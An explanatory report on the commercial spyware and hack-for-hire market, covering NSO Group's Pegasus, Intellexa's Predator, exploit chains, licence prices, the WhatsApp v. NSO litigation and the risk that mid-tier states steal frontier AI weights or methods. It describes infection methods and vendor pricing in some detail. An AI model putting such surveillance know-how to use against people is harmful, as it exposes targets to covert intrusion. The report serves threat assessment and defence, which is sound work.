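# Commercial spyware and hack-for-hire: what mid-tier states can buy, and whether it reaches frontier AI developers

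## What governments can buy, and what an AI developer has to protect

Commercial spyware is software that gives an operator covert remote access to a phone or computer and the data on it. Private companies sell it, mostly to governments. The companies that develop it, which researchers call commercial surveillance vendors, usually also supply the means of getting it onto a target's device. Hack-for-hire firms break into accounts or devices for a client and hand over what they find, but keep the tools.

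In the early 2000s, only a few states could hack phones and computers at scale without the target noticing, according to John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society (*John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2022). By 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, judged that the market was giving dozens of states without skilled people of their own a capability that "would otherwise take decades to develop" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Nearly 100 countries have acquired cellphone spyware ‘and they’re using it’*, 2025).

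Most of the victims researchers have identified are journalists, activists, opposition politicians and foreign officials. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are a different sort of target. A thief would want very large files kept on their guarded servers, as well as what their employees know and discuss in messages. Phone spyware is much better suited to stealing that knowledge than the files.

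### Exploits, chains, zero-days and zero-clicks

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a device do something its owner did not allow. One exploit is often not enough to take over a current phone, because the operating system runs programs in sandboxes, which limit what each program can access. An attacker who breaks into the browser is still confined to the browser. Attackers therefore build exploit chains, in which several exploits run in sequence and each uses the access gained by the previous one.

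*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat intelligence group of the past year's attacks, describes three flaws that attackers chained together against Android phones. The first was in Chrome's renderer, which processes web pages, and let the attackers run code inside the browser's sandbox. The second was in the library Chrome uses to drive a Qualcomm graphics chip, and let them escape the sandbox into the browser's graphics process. The third was in the chip's driver and took them towards the core of the operating system. If Google or Qualcomm fixes any one of the three, the chain fails on every phone that installs the fix, so a spyware vendor has to keep finding or buying replacements.

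A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Google's analysts count one only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public, so their figures exclude unused flaws in a vendor's stockpile. An exploit can also combine a zero-day with flaws that already have patches. In late 2025 Google's team obtained an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access appliance that used two flaws SonicWall had already patched and one it had not.

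A zero-click attack infects a device without any action by its user. Scott-Railton gives the example of a phone lying on a bedside table at two in the morning while the operator works from another continent. A one-click attack needs a tap, and the behaviour of a single app can determine whether that tap is necessary. Google's analysts examined malicious image files, apparently sent over WhatsApp, that attacked an image-reading service on Samsung phones. One flaw in that service, without being combined with others, was enough to expose every photo and video in the phone's media library. But WhatsApp does not automatically download pictures from strangers, so the target would have had to tap the image, and Charrier and colleagues found no evidence that the attackers had a way round this.

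Many hacks don't require a software flaw. In phishing, for example, the attacker tricks a person into giving up a password or opening a malicious link or file.

### Four things a government can pay for

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, says this market includes hack-for-hire services, off-the-shelf products and individual capabilities such as zero-click exploits. The NCSC's list also includes customisable frameworks for building tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*. Governments can also hire foreign hackers directly. These purchases differ mainly in how much skill the buyer still has to supply.

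A government that buys a finished product needs little of its own, because the vendor provides the spyware, the exploits that install it and the software for running it. The vendor can also replace exploits when Apple and Google fix the flaws they rely on. Michael Casey, who headed the US government's counterintelligence centre, described some of these products in January 2025 as "plug and play". Some vendors charge for the spyware and allow unlimited targets, while others charge by the number of targets in a period. Scott-Railton believes that NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, often licenses by simultaneous infection. A customer with ten licences can then watch only ten devices at a time, but it might spy on hundreds of people in a year by infecting each phone briefly. Vendors can also limit how buyers use the product, and some companies say they prevent attacks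 on people in the United States or on US phone numbers.

A single exploit is closer to a component. It gives the buyer a way through one piece of software, but the buyer still needs the rest of the exploit chain, the spyware, a means of delivery, servers to receive the data and people to run the operation. Exploit brokers handle part of this trade, buying flaws from researchers and reselling them. A good exploit can take up a large share of a modest budget. In a study of AI security, the American research organisation RAND (2024) gave $500,000 as an illustrative estimate, not a market quote, for buying or developing an exploit that lets an attacker run code through Chrome.

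According to Scott-Railton, vendors often recruit their developers from among veterans of the intelligence services of US allies. A government with enough money can also hire experienced foreigners directly for its own operations, as the United Arab Emirates did in a programme called Project Raven. The government then directs the work and chooses the targets, and no vendor can refuse. But it depends on people who may leave and who remain subject to the laws of their home countries.

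A client who wants only the data can give a hack-for-hire firm a person's name and wait for the contents of that person's mailbox. The client needs almost no technical ability to do this but also gains none, so it has to pay the firm again for each new target.

### Which states are mid-tier

Scott-Railton divides governments into "Tier A" states and "pay-to-play" customers. Tier A states have a steady supply of scientists and engineers, and often domestic developers who sell only to them and a few allies. His examples are the United States, France, Britain, Israel, Russia, China and Australia. Pay-to-play governments may lack that talent, but they have money. In this market, a mid-tier state is a pay-to-play government with funds and intelligence needs but no native hacking programme on the scale of the American, Chinese or Russian ones.

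"Mid-tier" is a loose term, best read as a description of how a government gets most of its capability at a given time rather than as a fixed rank. The United Arab Emirates hired foreigners because it lacked people of its own, yet The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* lists it alongside China and Russia as a base for state-sponsored groups that Google linked to zero-days in 2025. Scott-Railton noted in 2022 that a growing list of government customers were building their own capabilities while they continued to buy. A state may also have good access to phones, for example, but little experience of breaking into a well-defended company network.

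### How many buyers and sellers

In April 2023 the NCSC said that more than 80 countries had bought phone spyware, according to Breaking Defense. An earlier Carnegie Endowment (2023) paper found that at least 74 governments had contracted with commercial firms for spyware between 2011 and 2023. Casey said "nearly 100" countries in January 2025. The NCSC put the number at around 100 in April 2026, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026).

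The rise from 74 to 100 in three years probably reflects some real growth, but the counts did not measure the same thing. The NCSC's 2023 assessment drew partly on classified intelligence, as The Record reported at the time, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. Casey gave a round number in a webinar. Some of the rise may be older purchases coming to light. The counts also give a government that once bought a basic tool for Android phones the same weight as one with a current subscription to zero-click attacks on iPhones.

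On the selling side, the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, mapped 435 entities in 42 countries. Most of them do not make spyware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Spyware Vendors' Nebulous Ecosystem Helps Them Evade Sanctions* lists 49 vendors, 36 subsidiaries, 24 partner firms, 20 suppliers, 32 holding companies, 95 investors and 179 individuals. A later edition of the research covered 561 entities in 46 countries, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. The Atlantic Council calls its sample incomplete, and companies in this business change their names often enough that any list goes out of date.

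### Google's count of zero-days in 2025

The flaws that defenders catch in use are better evidence of the quality of what is on sale. Google's analysts tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023, and could say who was behind 42 of them. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* reports that Google credited commercial surveillance vendors with the first use of 15 and state-sponsored espionage groups with 12. Including the cases that Google marked as likely, the totals are 18 and 15, and financially motivated criminals account for the other nine. This was the first year in Google's records that vendors led.

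The lead is narrow. Nobody has publicly tied the remaining 48 zero-days in Google's data to an attacker, and the order would reverse if a handful of them came from the trailing group.

Another problem is that Google counts flaws, not operations. Vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, where a single break-in can use three or more flaws, so five chains of three flaws each would produce a total of 15. Charrier and colleagues themselves attribute the rise in mobile zero-days, from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly to longer chains and partly to researchers recovering more of each chain than in earlier years.

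Detection is uneven as well. State espionage groups favour edge devices, the routers, firewalls and remote-access appliances between a company's network and the internet. Most of these devices cannot run the software that defenders use to spot intrusions, and Google thinks its count of 14 edge-device zero-days is too low. This undercount makes states look less active than they are. But Google also thinks vendors have become more careful about hiding their work, so it is hard to say which group is undercounted more.

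Attributing an attack to a vendor does not identify the government customer behind it, or show how many people that government attacked and what it took from them.

Zero-days used to be mainly a sign that a state had a strong hacking programme of its own. Now a good share of those that Google can trace come from companies that will supply governments without one. Google attributed 18 of the 2025 zero-days to these vendors and at least ten to groups linked to China, which leaves about five for all other states' own hackers combined.

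Which products the zero-days target may matter more to an AI developer than how many there are. Just over half of the zero-days that Google traced to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances, which can give an attacker access to an organisation's network. The spyware vendors mostly kept to phones and browsers, which are used to reach individuals.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

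Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The thief still needs chips and the model's architecture (its basic design), though RAND thinks an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights. But the thief avoids the cost of training. RAND cited reported figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

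RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. A transfer that large is easier to notice and block. Developers can also keep the weights in only a few places. Most staff who use a model don't need to read the whole file, so they can work through an interface that resists copying. Even the second-lowest of RAND's five security levels for weights requires a developer to keep them on servers and off laptops.

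Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build and run, such as a new architecture, a better way of cleaning training data, or a method for improving a model after its main training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the study of weights, reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A developer with a year's lead in methods could therefore get the same result with roughly a third of the computing power.

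Some insights are bulky, such as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit in a few sentences, and an idea's size is a poor guide to its importance. Experts at the RAND team's workshop thought something as consequential as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Insights are also hard to lock away because people need them to do their jobs. They are in code, design documents, chat channels, slides and people's memories, and many of the 44 attack routes the team catalogued involve no hacking.

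The value of the two assets would also depend on the thief. Stolen weights are useful at once to anyone who can run them, but they are only one model, and a better one will replace it. A stolen training method can improve every model its new owner builds, provided the owner has the computing power, data and engineers to build any. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without those resources could still sell the method or pass it to someone who has them. A government that has to buy its hackers may well be short of AI engineers too, so the weights would be more useful to many mid-tier states, although the training method would be easier to steal. An employee's phone will not contain a frontier model's weights, but it may contain a written discussion of how the company trained the model, and spyware that can switch on the microphone can also record spoken discussions.

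### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. This common scale helps compare the capability a government can buy with what a theft would require.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the attackers start with | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
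| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
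| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top-priority operations of the strongest states |

RAND puts insiders and criminal syndicates together at OC3 because defending against either takes about the same investment. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but already has access to sensitive systems.

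The scale rates operations, not countries, and its levels are points on a continuum. An agency that can mount an OC4 operation will also run many smaller ones. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most.

Buyers are hard to place on the OC scale. A mid-tier government can easily spend $10 million but may not have 100 people who know how to use it. Paying a vendor gives it the output of a skilled team whose costs are shared with other customers. That work might be at or near OC4, but only against the devices the vendor has chosen to attack. The strongest states also have a cost advantage. RAND notes that they reuse the attacks they develop, so each new operation costs them much less than the full price of the capability would suggest. However, some of what separates OC4 from OC3 is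 not for sale, and any government can provide it for itself. It can give its operatives legal cover and intercept communications on its own territory, which would help if an AI company's employee visited the country.

The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 can do than about those at OC4 and OC5. A well-funded mid-tier buyer with a serious interest in an AI developer would probably fall around the boundary between OC3 and OC4, where the experts start to disagree more.

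## NSO Group's Pegasus: access to phones sold as a product

Pegasus, the phone spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, is probably the best-documented product in this market. The news site CyberScoop traces its discovery to an attack a decade ago on the pro-democracy activist Ahmed Mansoor. For years, most of what outsiders knew about Pegasus came from examining victims' phones. An infected phone can hold evidence of the attack and sometimes of the method, but it reveals little about who ran the servers or what the customer paid. Much of that information came out in a lawsuit WhatsApp filed in California in 2019, because NSO's executives had to answer questions under oath.

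### From a phone number to the phone's contents

The court record is fullest on attacks from 2018 to 2020 that reached phones through WhatsApp. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024) explains that WhatsApp normally connects two users through a signalling server, which sets up the connection, and a relay server, which then carries the data between them. NSO's engineers took WhatsApp's code apart to learn how it worked and built a modified version of the app, which they called the WhatsApp Installation Server. WhatsApp and Meta's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025) says that NSO used this app to create messages with hidden malicious code. NSO sent the messages through WhatsApp's own servers, and they led to the installation of Pegasus on the target's phone.

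The customer only had to enter the target's number and press "Install", and the system did the rest automatically, according to testimony from Josh Shaner, a former employee of NSO's American affiliate Westbridge. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* also reports testimony from Ramon Eshkar, an NSO vice-president, that NSO obtained the WhatsApp accounts used in the attacks. Eshkar said NSO also set up and controlled the servers that implanted Pegasus and delivered the stolen data to the customer.

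Pegasus then gave the customer access to nearly everything on the phone. Tamir Gazneli, NSO's head of research and development, testified in September 2024 that it could still obtain "unlimited access" to a device, including its owner's calls, locations and plans, and could turn on the microphone and camera. Encrypted messaging does not prevent this. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them, but Pegasus runs on one of those devices and can read whatever the device's owner can.

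None of this required a mistake by the target. NSO's executives acknowledged at trial that Pegasus's financial value depended on invisible, zero-click installation (Swift, 2025, *WhatsApp lawyers press NSO executives on deployment of 'invisible' Pegasus spyware*). A customer with a zero-click attack needs only the target's phone number, while a customer with only one-click attacks has to write a message the target will believe, which takes some knowledge of that person and often of their language.

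### How much of the work NSO did

NSO has long described its role differently. A spokesperson told The Record that only clients operate the system and that neither the company nor its employees can see the intelligence it gathers. NSO also told a court in Thailand that it "does not operate or utilize its products". The dispute is partly about what "operate" means. Customers operated the system in the sense that they chose the target and started the attack. But Yaron Shohat, now NSO's chief executive, conceded that customers did not handle the installation themselves, which he called "a matter for NSO and the system".

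It is less clear whether NSO could read what its customers stole. A company can run a server that carries data without being able to read it, for instance if the spyware encrypts the data for the customer first. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, thinks the testimony suggests that NSO may have had access. The source code might have settled this, but NSO offered only the code from a single server, and only to Israeli citizens in Israel. Many of the most damaging passages became public through filings by WhatsApp's lawyers, who chose the ones that helped their case.

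NSO also maintained Pegasus, so when WhatsApp blocked an attack method, customers only had to wait for NSO to replace it. CyberScoop's *NSO Group used WhatsApp exploits after the messaging app sued* describes three successive methods. WhatsApp disabled the first, called Heaven, in 2018. NSO used a second, Eden, until WhatsApp detected and blocked it in May 2019, and then built a third, Erised, which worked until at least May 2020. When WhatsApp's lawyers asked Gazneli whether NSO still worked to get around WhatsApp's security, he answered "this is our business".

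NSO's research and development unit, which finds flaws and works out how to exploit them, spent about $52 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024, according to *Seven things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*. NSO's customers share that cost.

The customer still has to decide whose phone is worth infecting, find the right number and interpret the data collected. These are ordinary tasks for a police force or intelligence service that already taps phones. They could be harder with an AI researcher's phone, because the customer would have to recognise which of thousands of technical messages mattered.

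### What a licence cost and how many phones it covered

Sarit Bizinsky Gil, an NSO vice-president, testified at the trial that between 2018 and 2020 NSO charged European governments a "standard price" of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time. That is roughly $470,000 for each device a customer could hack at the same time. The Jerusalem Post reported that the ability to hack phones outside the customer's country cost another $1 million or $2 million. *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* mentions a charge of about $1 million for "covert vectors".

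WhatsApp's damages expert gave a similar figure, saying that a one-year licence for the WhatsApp attack methods cost up to $6.8 million and that NSO took in at least $31 million from those methods in 2019. At the top price, that would be four or five licences. Shohat gave a much wider range for access to Pegasus, from about $3 million to about $30 million. The $7 million figure is therefore best read as a list price for one group of customers several years ago. Governments elsewhere may have paid much more or less.

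RAND's illustrative price for a single exploit that runs code through Chrome was $500,000. NSO's European customers paid about $7 million for a complete working system, and NSO replaced the parts that broke. The charge for foreign targets would have brought the total to $8 million or $9 million. That is just within RAND's $10 million budget for an OC4 operation, the level of many state intelligence agencies, but the licence works only on phones.

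The limit of 15 applies only to phones infected at the same time, so a customer can move between targets and return to the same people. A customer that knows when a target will be doing something interesting can therefore learn a lot while infecting only a few phones at once. Someone used Pegasus at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021 against Carlos Dada and colleagues at the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks became more frequent in the days before El Faro published major investigations.

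WhatsApp's count of targets is further evidence that customers moved their licences from phone to phone. WhatsApp identified about 1,400 targeted users in an attack that NSO said lasted roughly 40 days. Covering that many phones at once would have taken more than 90 standard licences, far more than NSO appears to have sold, judging by the 2019 revenue figure. Some attempts may have failed and some customers may have had larger licences, but many customers probably did switch between phones. The total number of devices hacked over several years is less certain. The Jerusalem Post reported Gazneli's testimony that NSO broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020. *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, by WhatsApp's law firm Davis Polk, says NSO's executives admitted to hacking up to tens of thousands.

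A government may not have to pay for spyware itself. The New York Times reported before the trial that the CIA had paid for Djibouti's purchase of NSO spyware and that the FBI had bought it for testing. Court records showed that the two agencies together paid NSO $7.6 million.

### Targets abroad and American numbers

The extra charge for foreign phones suggests that NSO could control where each customer was able to attack. If so, it could presumably also block attacks on American numbers, as some companies in this market say they do. The testimony about NSO's servers makes such a block more believable, because a company that supplies the accounts and runs the servers can refuse to send an attack, while one that only hands over software would struggle to stop a determined customer. NSO's denials that it operates Pegasus are therefore hard to reconcile with any promise to police its use.

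But a block on numbers protects people only if they use a number it covers. An American who moves abroad and takes a local number would fall outside it, as would a foreign employee of an American company who works from another country. When the US government blacklisted NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, in November 2021, it said it had found that foreign governments had used their spyware against people of this general kind, including officials, businesspeople, academics and embassy workers. It did not say how many of them were American or what kind of phone numbers they had.

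A rule against targeting American phone numbers would also not protect American servers. The court found that NSO's code passed through WhatsApp's servers in California 43 times in May 2019, regardless of which country the targeted phones were in.

Any block on targeting American phones is probably a setting the vendor can change for a particular customer, rather than a technical limit of the product. Shohat testified that Francisco Partners, the San Francisco investment firm that owned NSO until February 2019, suggested setting up Westbridge to win sales in North America. American police would have had little use for a tool that couldn't reach American phones. An AI developer whose staff mostly carry American phones would therefore be relying on the vendor's continued refusal to lift the block.

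### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp detected the Eden attacks in May 2019 and sued NSO that October, accusing it of violating the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a similar California law, and WhatsApp's terms of service. The roughly 1,400 targeted users were in 20 countries, according to Access Now.

In June 2020 NSO asked the judge to deny the request for an injunction, a court order to stop. Its lawyers argued that the alleged attacks had ended on May 13, 2019, and that "Nothing" had happened since. Evidence that emerged later showed that NSO had kept using Erised to install Pegasus through WhatsApp for months after WhatsApp sued.

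Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled on December 20, 2024 that NSO was liable on all three claims. NSO had repeatedly failed to hand over evidence, most importantly the Pegasus source code in a form WhatsApp could use. As a sanction, Hamilton accepted that NSO had deliberately chosen to use WhatsApp's California servers, which helped establish the court's jurisdiction. Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* considers the ruling a rather limited precedent, because Hamilton relied on sanctions and left important legal questions open.

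Jurisdiction has been a serious obstacle for NSO's victims. A federal judge in California dismissed the El Faro journalists' lawsuit on September 30, 2026, although they argued that the attacks had used infrastructure in the state. The journalists had wanted the court to make NSO name the customer behind the attacks. Jurisdiction was less of an obstacle for WhatsApp, partly because it is an American company based in the district where it sued. Most leading American AI developers would also be able to sue in their home district.

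A six-day trial on damages followed, and in May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. NSO may not have been able to pay. Shohat testified that the company was "struggling to keep our head above water", and its parent company had about $3.2 million in the bank in both 2023 and 2024.

On October 17, 2025, Hamilton reduced the punitive award to $4,002,471, exactly nine times the compensation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) explains that, under appeals-court precedent, punitive damages could exceed that ratio only if NSO's conduct was "particularly egregious". Hamilton thought there had been too few cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era to say that it was. The final judgment came to $4,447,190, according to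 Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). That is less than two-thirds of the standard price NSO had charged a European government.

The permanent injunction Hamilton granted in the same order was a bigger threat to NSO, which had argued that an injunction could force it out of business. She barred NSO from reverse-engineering WhatsApp's code and creating new WhatsApp accounts, and required it to delete code related to the service. But she limited the injunction to WhatsApp, although WhatsApp's lawyers had asked her to protect all of Meta's platforms, and she did not extend it to NSO's government customers. NSO could still look for ways into phones through other companies' software.

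NSO appealed in November 2025, challenging liability, damages and the injunction. It called the likely damage to its business "catastrophic" and asked Hamilton to suspend the injunction during the appeal, according to Smalley's *NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case* (2025). She refused in December, finding that NSO had not made a strong showing that it would win on liability, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025). The Knight Institute's case page, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), lists the appeal as still at the briefing stage. The institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief supporting WhatsApp in May 2026.

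In June 2026, WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. According to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026), WhatsApp said it had disrupted new attempts, linked to NSO, to trick users into clicking malicious links to outside websites. The evidence came from a single Meta security engineer, Andrew Blaich, who had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts whose registration patterns, devices and connections to known NSO infrastructure matched what Meta had seen during earlier NSO testing.

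Hamilton denied the motion on October 16, 2026. Contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence", and she wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk in choosing to limit the level of detail". WhatsApp had withheld how Blaich found the accounts because it feared that spyware companies would learn to avoid detection. Smalley (2026) notes in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that Apple dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in September 2024 for much the same reason. Krapiva said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. That is probably too strong, given that WhatsApp won the main case, but any company trying to enforce such an injunction will have to choose between disclosing its detection methods and offering less detailed evidence.

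The injunction remains in force, and the October ruling didn't clear NSO of the new allegations. If those allegations are true, NSO was using or testing one-click attacks on WhatsApp, where it once had zero-click ones. That might mean WhatsApp's defences had improved, or equally that NSO had working zero-click attacks elsewhere and saw no need to risk one on WhatsApp.

### An infected iPhone in Serbia

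One such attack came to light in September 2026. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports that Pegasus infected the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement through a zero-click attack on iMessage. The forensic evidence dates the infection to December 2025 and January 2026, though Citizen Lab does not rule out other infections. The activist had sought help after Apple sent a threat notification, which it sends to users it believes have been targeted with spyware.

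The attack came about two months after Hamilton granted the injunction. It did not violate the injunction, because it went through iMessage, and Hamilton had also excluded government customers from the order. But NSO was evidently still able to supply at least one government with a zero-click attack on iPhones, despite years on the US blacklist, a lost lawsuit and its own warnings of financial ruin.

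The attack may not have worked on an up-to-date iPhone. Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025, eight months before the earliest signs of infection. If so, the student's phone was probably running older software, and the exploit was not a zero-day when the customer used it. This is an inference, because Citizen Lab did not publish the phone's iOS version.

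NSO may have had better exploits than the old one used in the Serbian case. Every use of an exploit gives Apple and researchers a chance to discover it, so a vendor has good reason to use an old one when the target's phone is out of date and save newer ones for harder targets. The case shows the minimum Pegasus could do that winter, but it doesn't show whether a customer could also have infected a fully updated iPhone.

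The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group that worked with Citizen Lab on the investigation, documented at least 14 people in the student movement, civil society and parliament who had recently received Apple's warnings. For 11 of them the warning is the main evidence, according to EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia*. Citizen Lab advises people who receive a warning to treat their phones as infected, but the warning doesn't show which company's spyware was involved or whether the attack worked. Researchers can rarely identify the customer behind a Pegasus infection, and they have not publicly done so in this case.

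Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) says that the Pegasus attacks on journalists it reported in March 2025 were the third case in two years in which it had found the spyware used against Serbian civil society. In the earlier cases, two people faced zero-click attacks, and an activist received a one-click link in July 2023.

Serbian activists have also faced a much simpler tool, an Android spyware called NoviSpy. Amnesty found a new version of it on another student's phone, and the evidence suggests that the authorities install it while detaining the phone's owner. A government that can take someone's phone has little need for a multimillion-dollar licence for something like Pegasus, except to target people it cannot detain or does not want to alert.

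An AI developer's employees would mostly be in that position relative to a foreign government. Their employer can make a purchased attack harder by requiring them to update their phones promptly, which would probably have stopped the attack in Serbia. Citizen Lab also recommends Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that makes the device more secure, for people who may be targets because of their work.

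## Intellexa's Predator: rented spyware aimed at a stronger state's officials

Predator is phone spyware that governments buy from Intellexa, a group of companies founded in 2018 by Tal Dilian, a former Israeli army officer, and several associates. Cytrox, a North Macedonian company in the group, developed Predator. It gives its operator much the same access to a phone as Pegasus, including encrypted chats, stored passwords and the microphone. But Pegasus customers have often needed only a phone number to infect a phone, while Predator relies almost entirely on getting the target's phone to open a malicious link, according to Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025). In 2023 one customer posted such links in Twitter replies that reached members of the US Congress.

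### What the leaked offers included

In February 2021 Intellexa offered a government agency a complete system for €13.6 million. The leaked proposal, *Predator Premium National System* (2021), let the customer have 20 phones infected at once and included a "magazine" of 400 successful infections in total. That is €680,000 per simultaneous infection, or €34,000 per infection if the customer used all 400. NSO's standard European price for Pegasus a year or more earlier was lower, at about $470,000 per simultaneous infection.

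The base price covered only phones inside the customer's country with local SIM cards. Adding foreign numbers cost another €3.5 million, for a total of €17.1 million. For €2.4 million more, the spyware would survive a restart of the phone. Without this option, the customer would have to infect the phone again after every restart, presumably using up another infection each time. An extra 100 infections cost €900,000.

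Intellexa would supply the hardware and software, install the system at the customer's site, train up to ten people and provide support around the clock. The customer would provide the cloud services, the web domains and the chain of servers that hides who is behind an attack. The proposal covered iPhone software up to iOS 14.3, which it described as the latest version. However, a note under the price said Intellexa would support a particular device or version only once it had the capability, so part of the price was for future exploits that Intellexa didn't guarantee.

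Another proposal, leaked in August 2022, offered ten simultaneous infections and a stock of 100 for about €8 million, according to SecurityWeek. Both proposals list asking prices, and buyers may have paid less. Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security signed a two-year deal worth €5.6 million in 2020, according to business records described in Amnesty International's *The Predator Files* (2023).

### From a link to an infected phone

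The operator creates a one-time link on Predator's dashboard and sends it to the target, usually disguised as a news article or something else the target might want to read. If the target opens it, a server delivers an exploit for the phone's browser, and further exploits break out of the browser's sandbox. Before the spyware installs, a small program checks the phone. Citizen Lab (2023) analyzed a sample captured in Egypt in September 2023 and found eight checks, most of which look for signs that the phone belongs to a security researcher. One reads the country in the phone's regional settings and stops the installation if it is the United States or Israel.

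This method fails if the target ignores the link. It can also expose the customer, because a suspicious target may pass the link to researchers. Zero-click attacks avoid both problems, but they are expensive and hard to develop. Intellexa instead sells ways of making the phone open the link without any action by the target.

Two of them, Mars and Jupiter, insert the link into the target's web traffic with the cooperation of an internet provider. Google's *0-days exploited by commercial surveillance vendor in Egypt* describes a similar attack, in which someone intercepted the web traffic of an opposition politician, Ahmed Eltantawy, to deliver a chain of three iPhone zero-days. Encrypted web connections have made such attacks much harder. Another system, Aladdin, shows the target a malicious advertisement, and Amnesty International says that viewing it is enough to start the infection. Aladdin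 was designed to identify the target's phone by its IP address, which a government can request from a mobile operator in its own country. The 2021 price list also includes a €950,000 backpack that attacks phones over nearby Wi-Fi and a €4.5 million surveillance vehicle.

Most of these methods depend on the customer's control of networks at home or on someone getting close to the target. To attack a person in Washington or San Francisco, a foreign government would have to send a team, find the target's IP address some other way, or go back to sending links. An employee who travels to the customer's country is easier to reach. In a case from Greece, Citizen Lab confirmed a Predator infection on the phone of Artemis Seaford, a former Meta manager with US and Greek nationality. The Greek intelligence service reportedly wiretapped her too.

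Predator also limits how quickly it sends data, so that unusual battery or network use doesn't give it away. According to an internal Intellexa document from July 2020, files normally have the lowest priority. If Predator infected an AI researcher's phone, the attacker would probably receive messages before large documents.

### The links on Twitter

From February to June 2023, a Twitter account in the name of Joseph Gordon replied to other people's posts with Predator links. Amnesty International found that the account targeted at least 50 social media accounts belonging to 27 individuals and 23 institutions. The Washington Post reported that more than a dozen of the posts targeted people in the United States.

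The Americans the account named included Representative Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senators Chris Murphy, John Hoeven and Gary Peters. It also sent links to CNN journalists, including Jim Sciutto, the network's chief national security analyst, and to Asia specialists at Washington think tanks. Its other targets included Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, the president of the European Parliament, European fisheries officials, and Thoibao.de, a Vietnamese news site based in Berlin.

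On April 14, Tsai posted about a meeting with Hoeven. A few hours later the account replied with a link to what looked like a South China Morning Post article about American defence contractors visiting Taiwan. The preview came from the newspaper's real site, but the link went to an imitation. Twitter sends a reply to everyone mentioned in the original post, so Hoeven's account would have received the link too.

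This makes it hard to tell which of the American politicians the operator was after. McCaul's account received a link because Taiwan's foreign ministry had mentioned him in a post. The US ambassador to Albania had mentioned Murphy and Peters in a post, an Albanian politician shared it, and the Gordon account replied to the politician with a headline about Albanian refugees. Peters's office told the Post it did not believe it had been targeted. The think-tank researchers, who work on Asian security, look like more deliberate targets.

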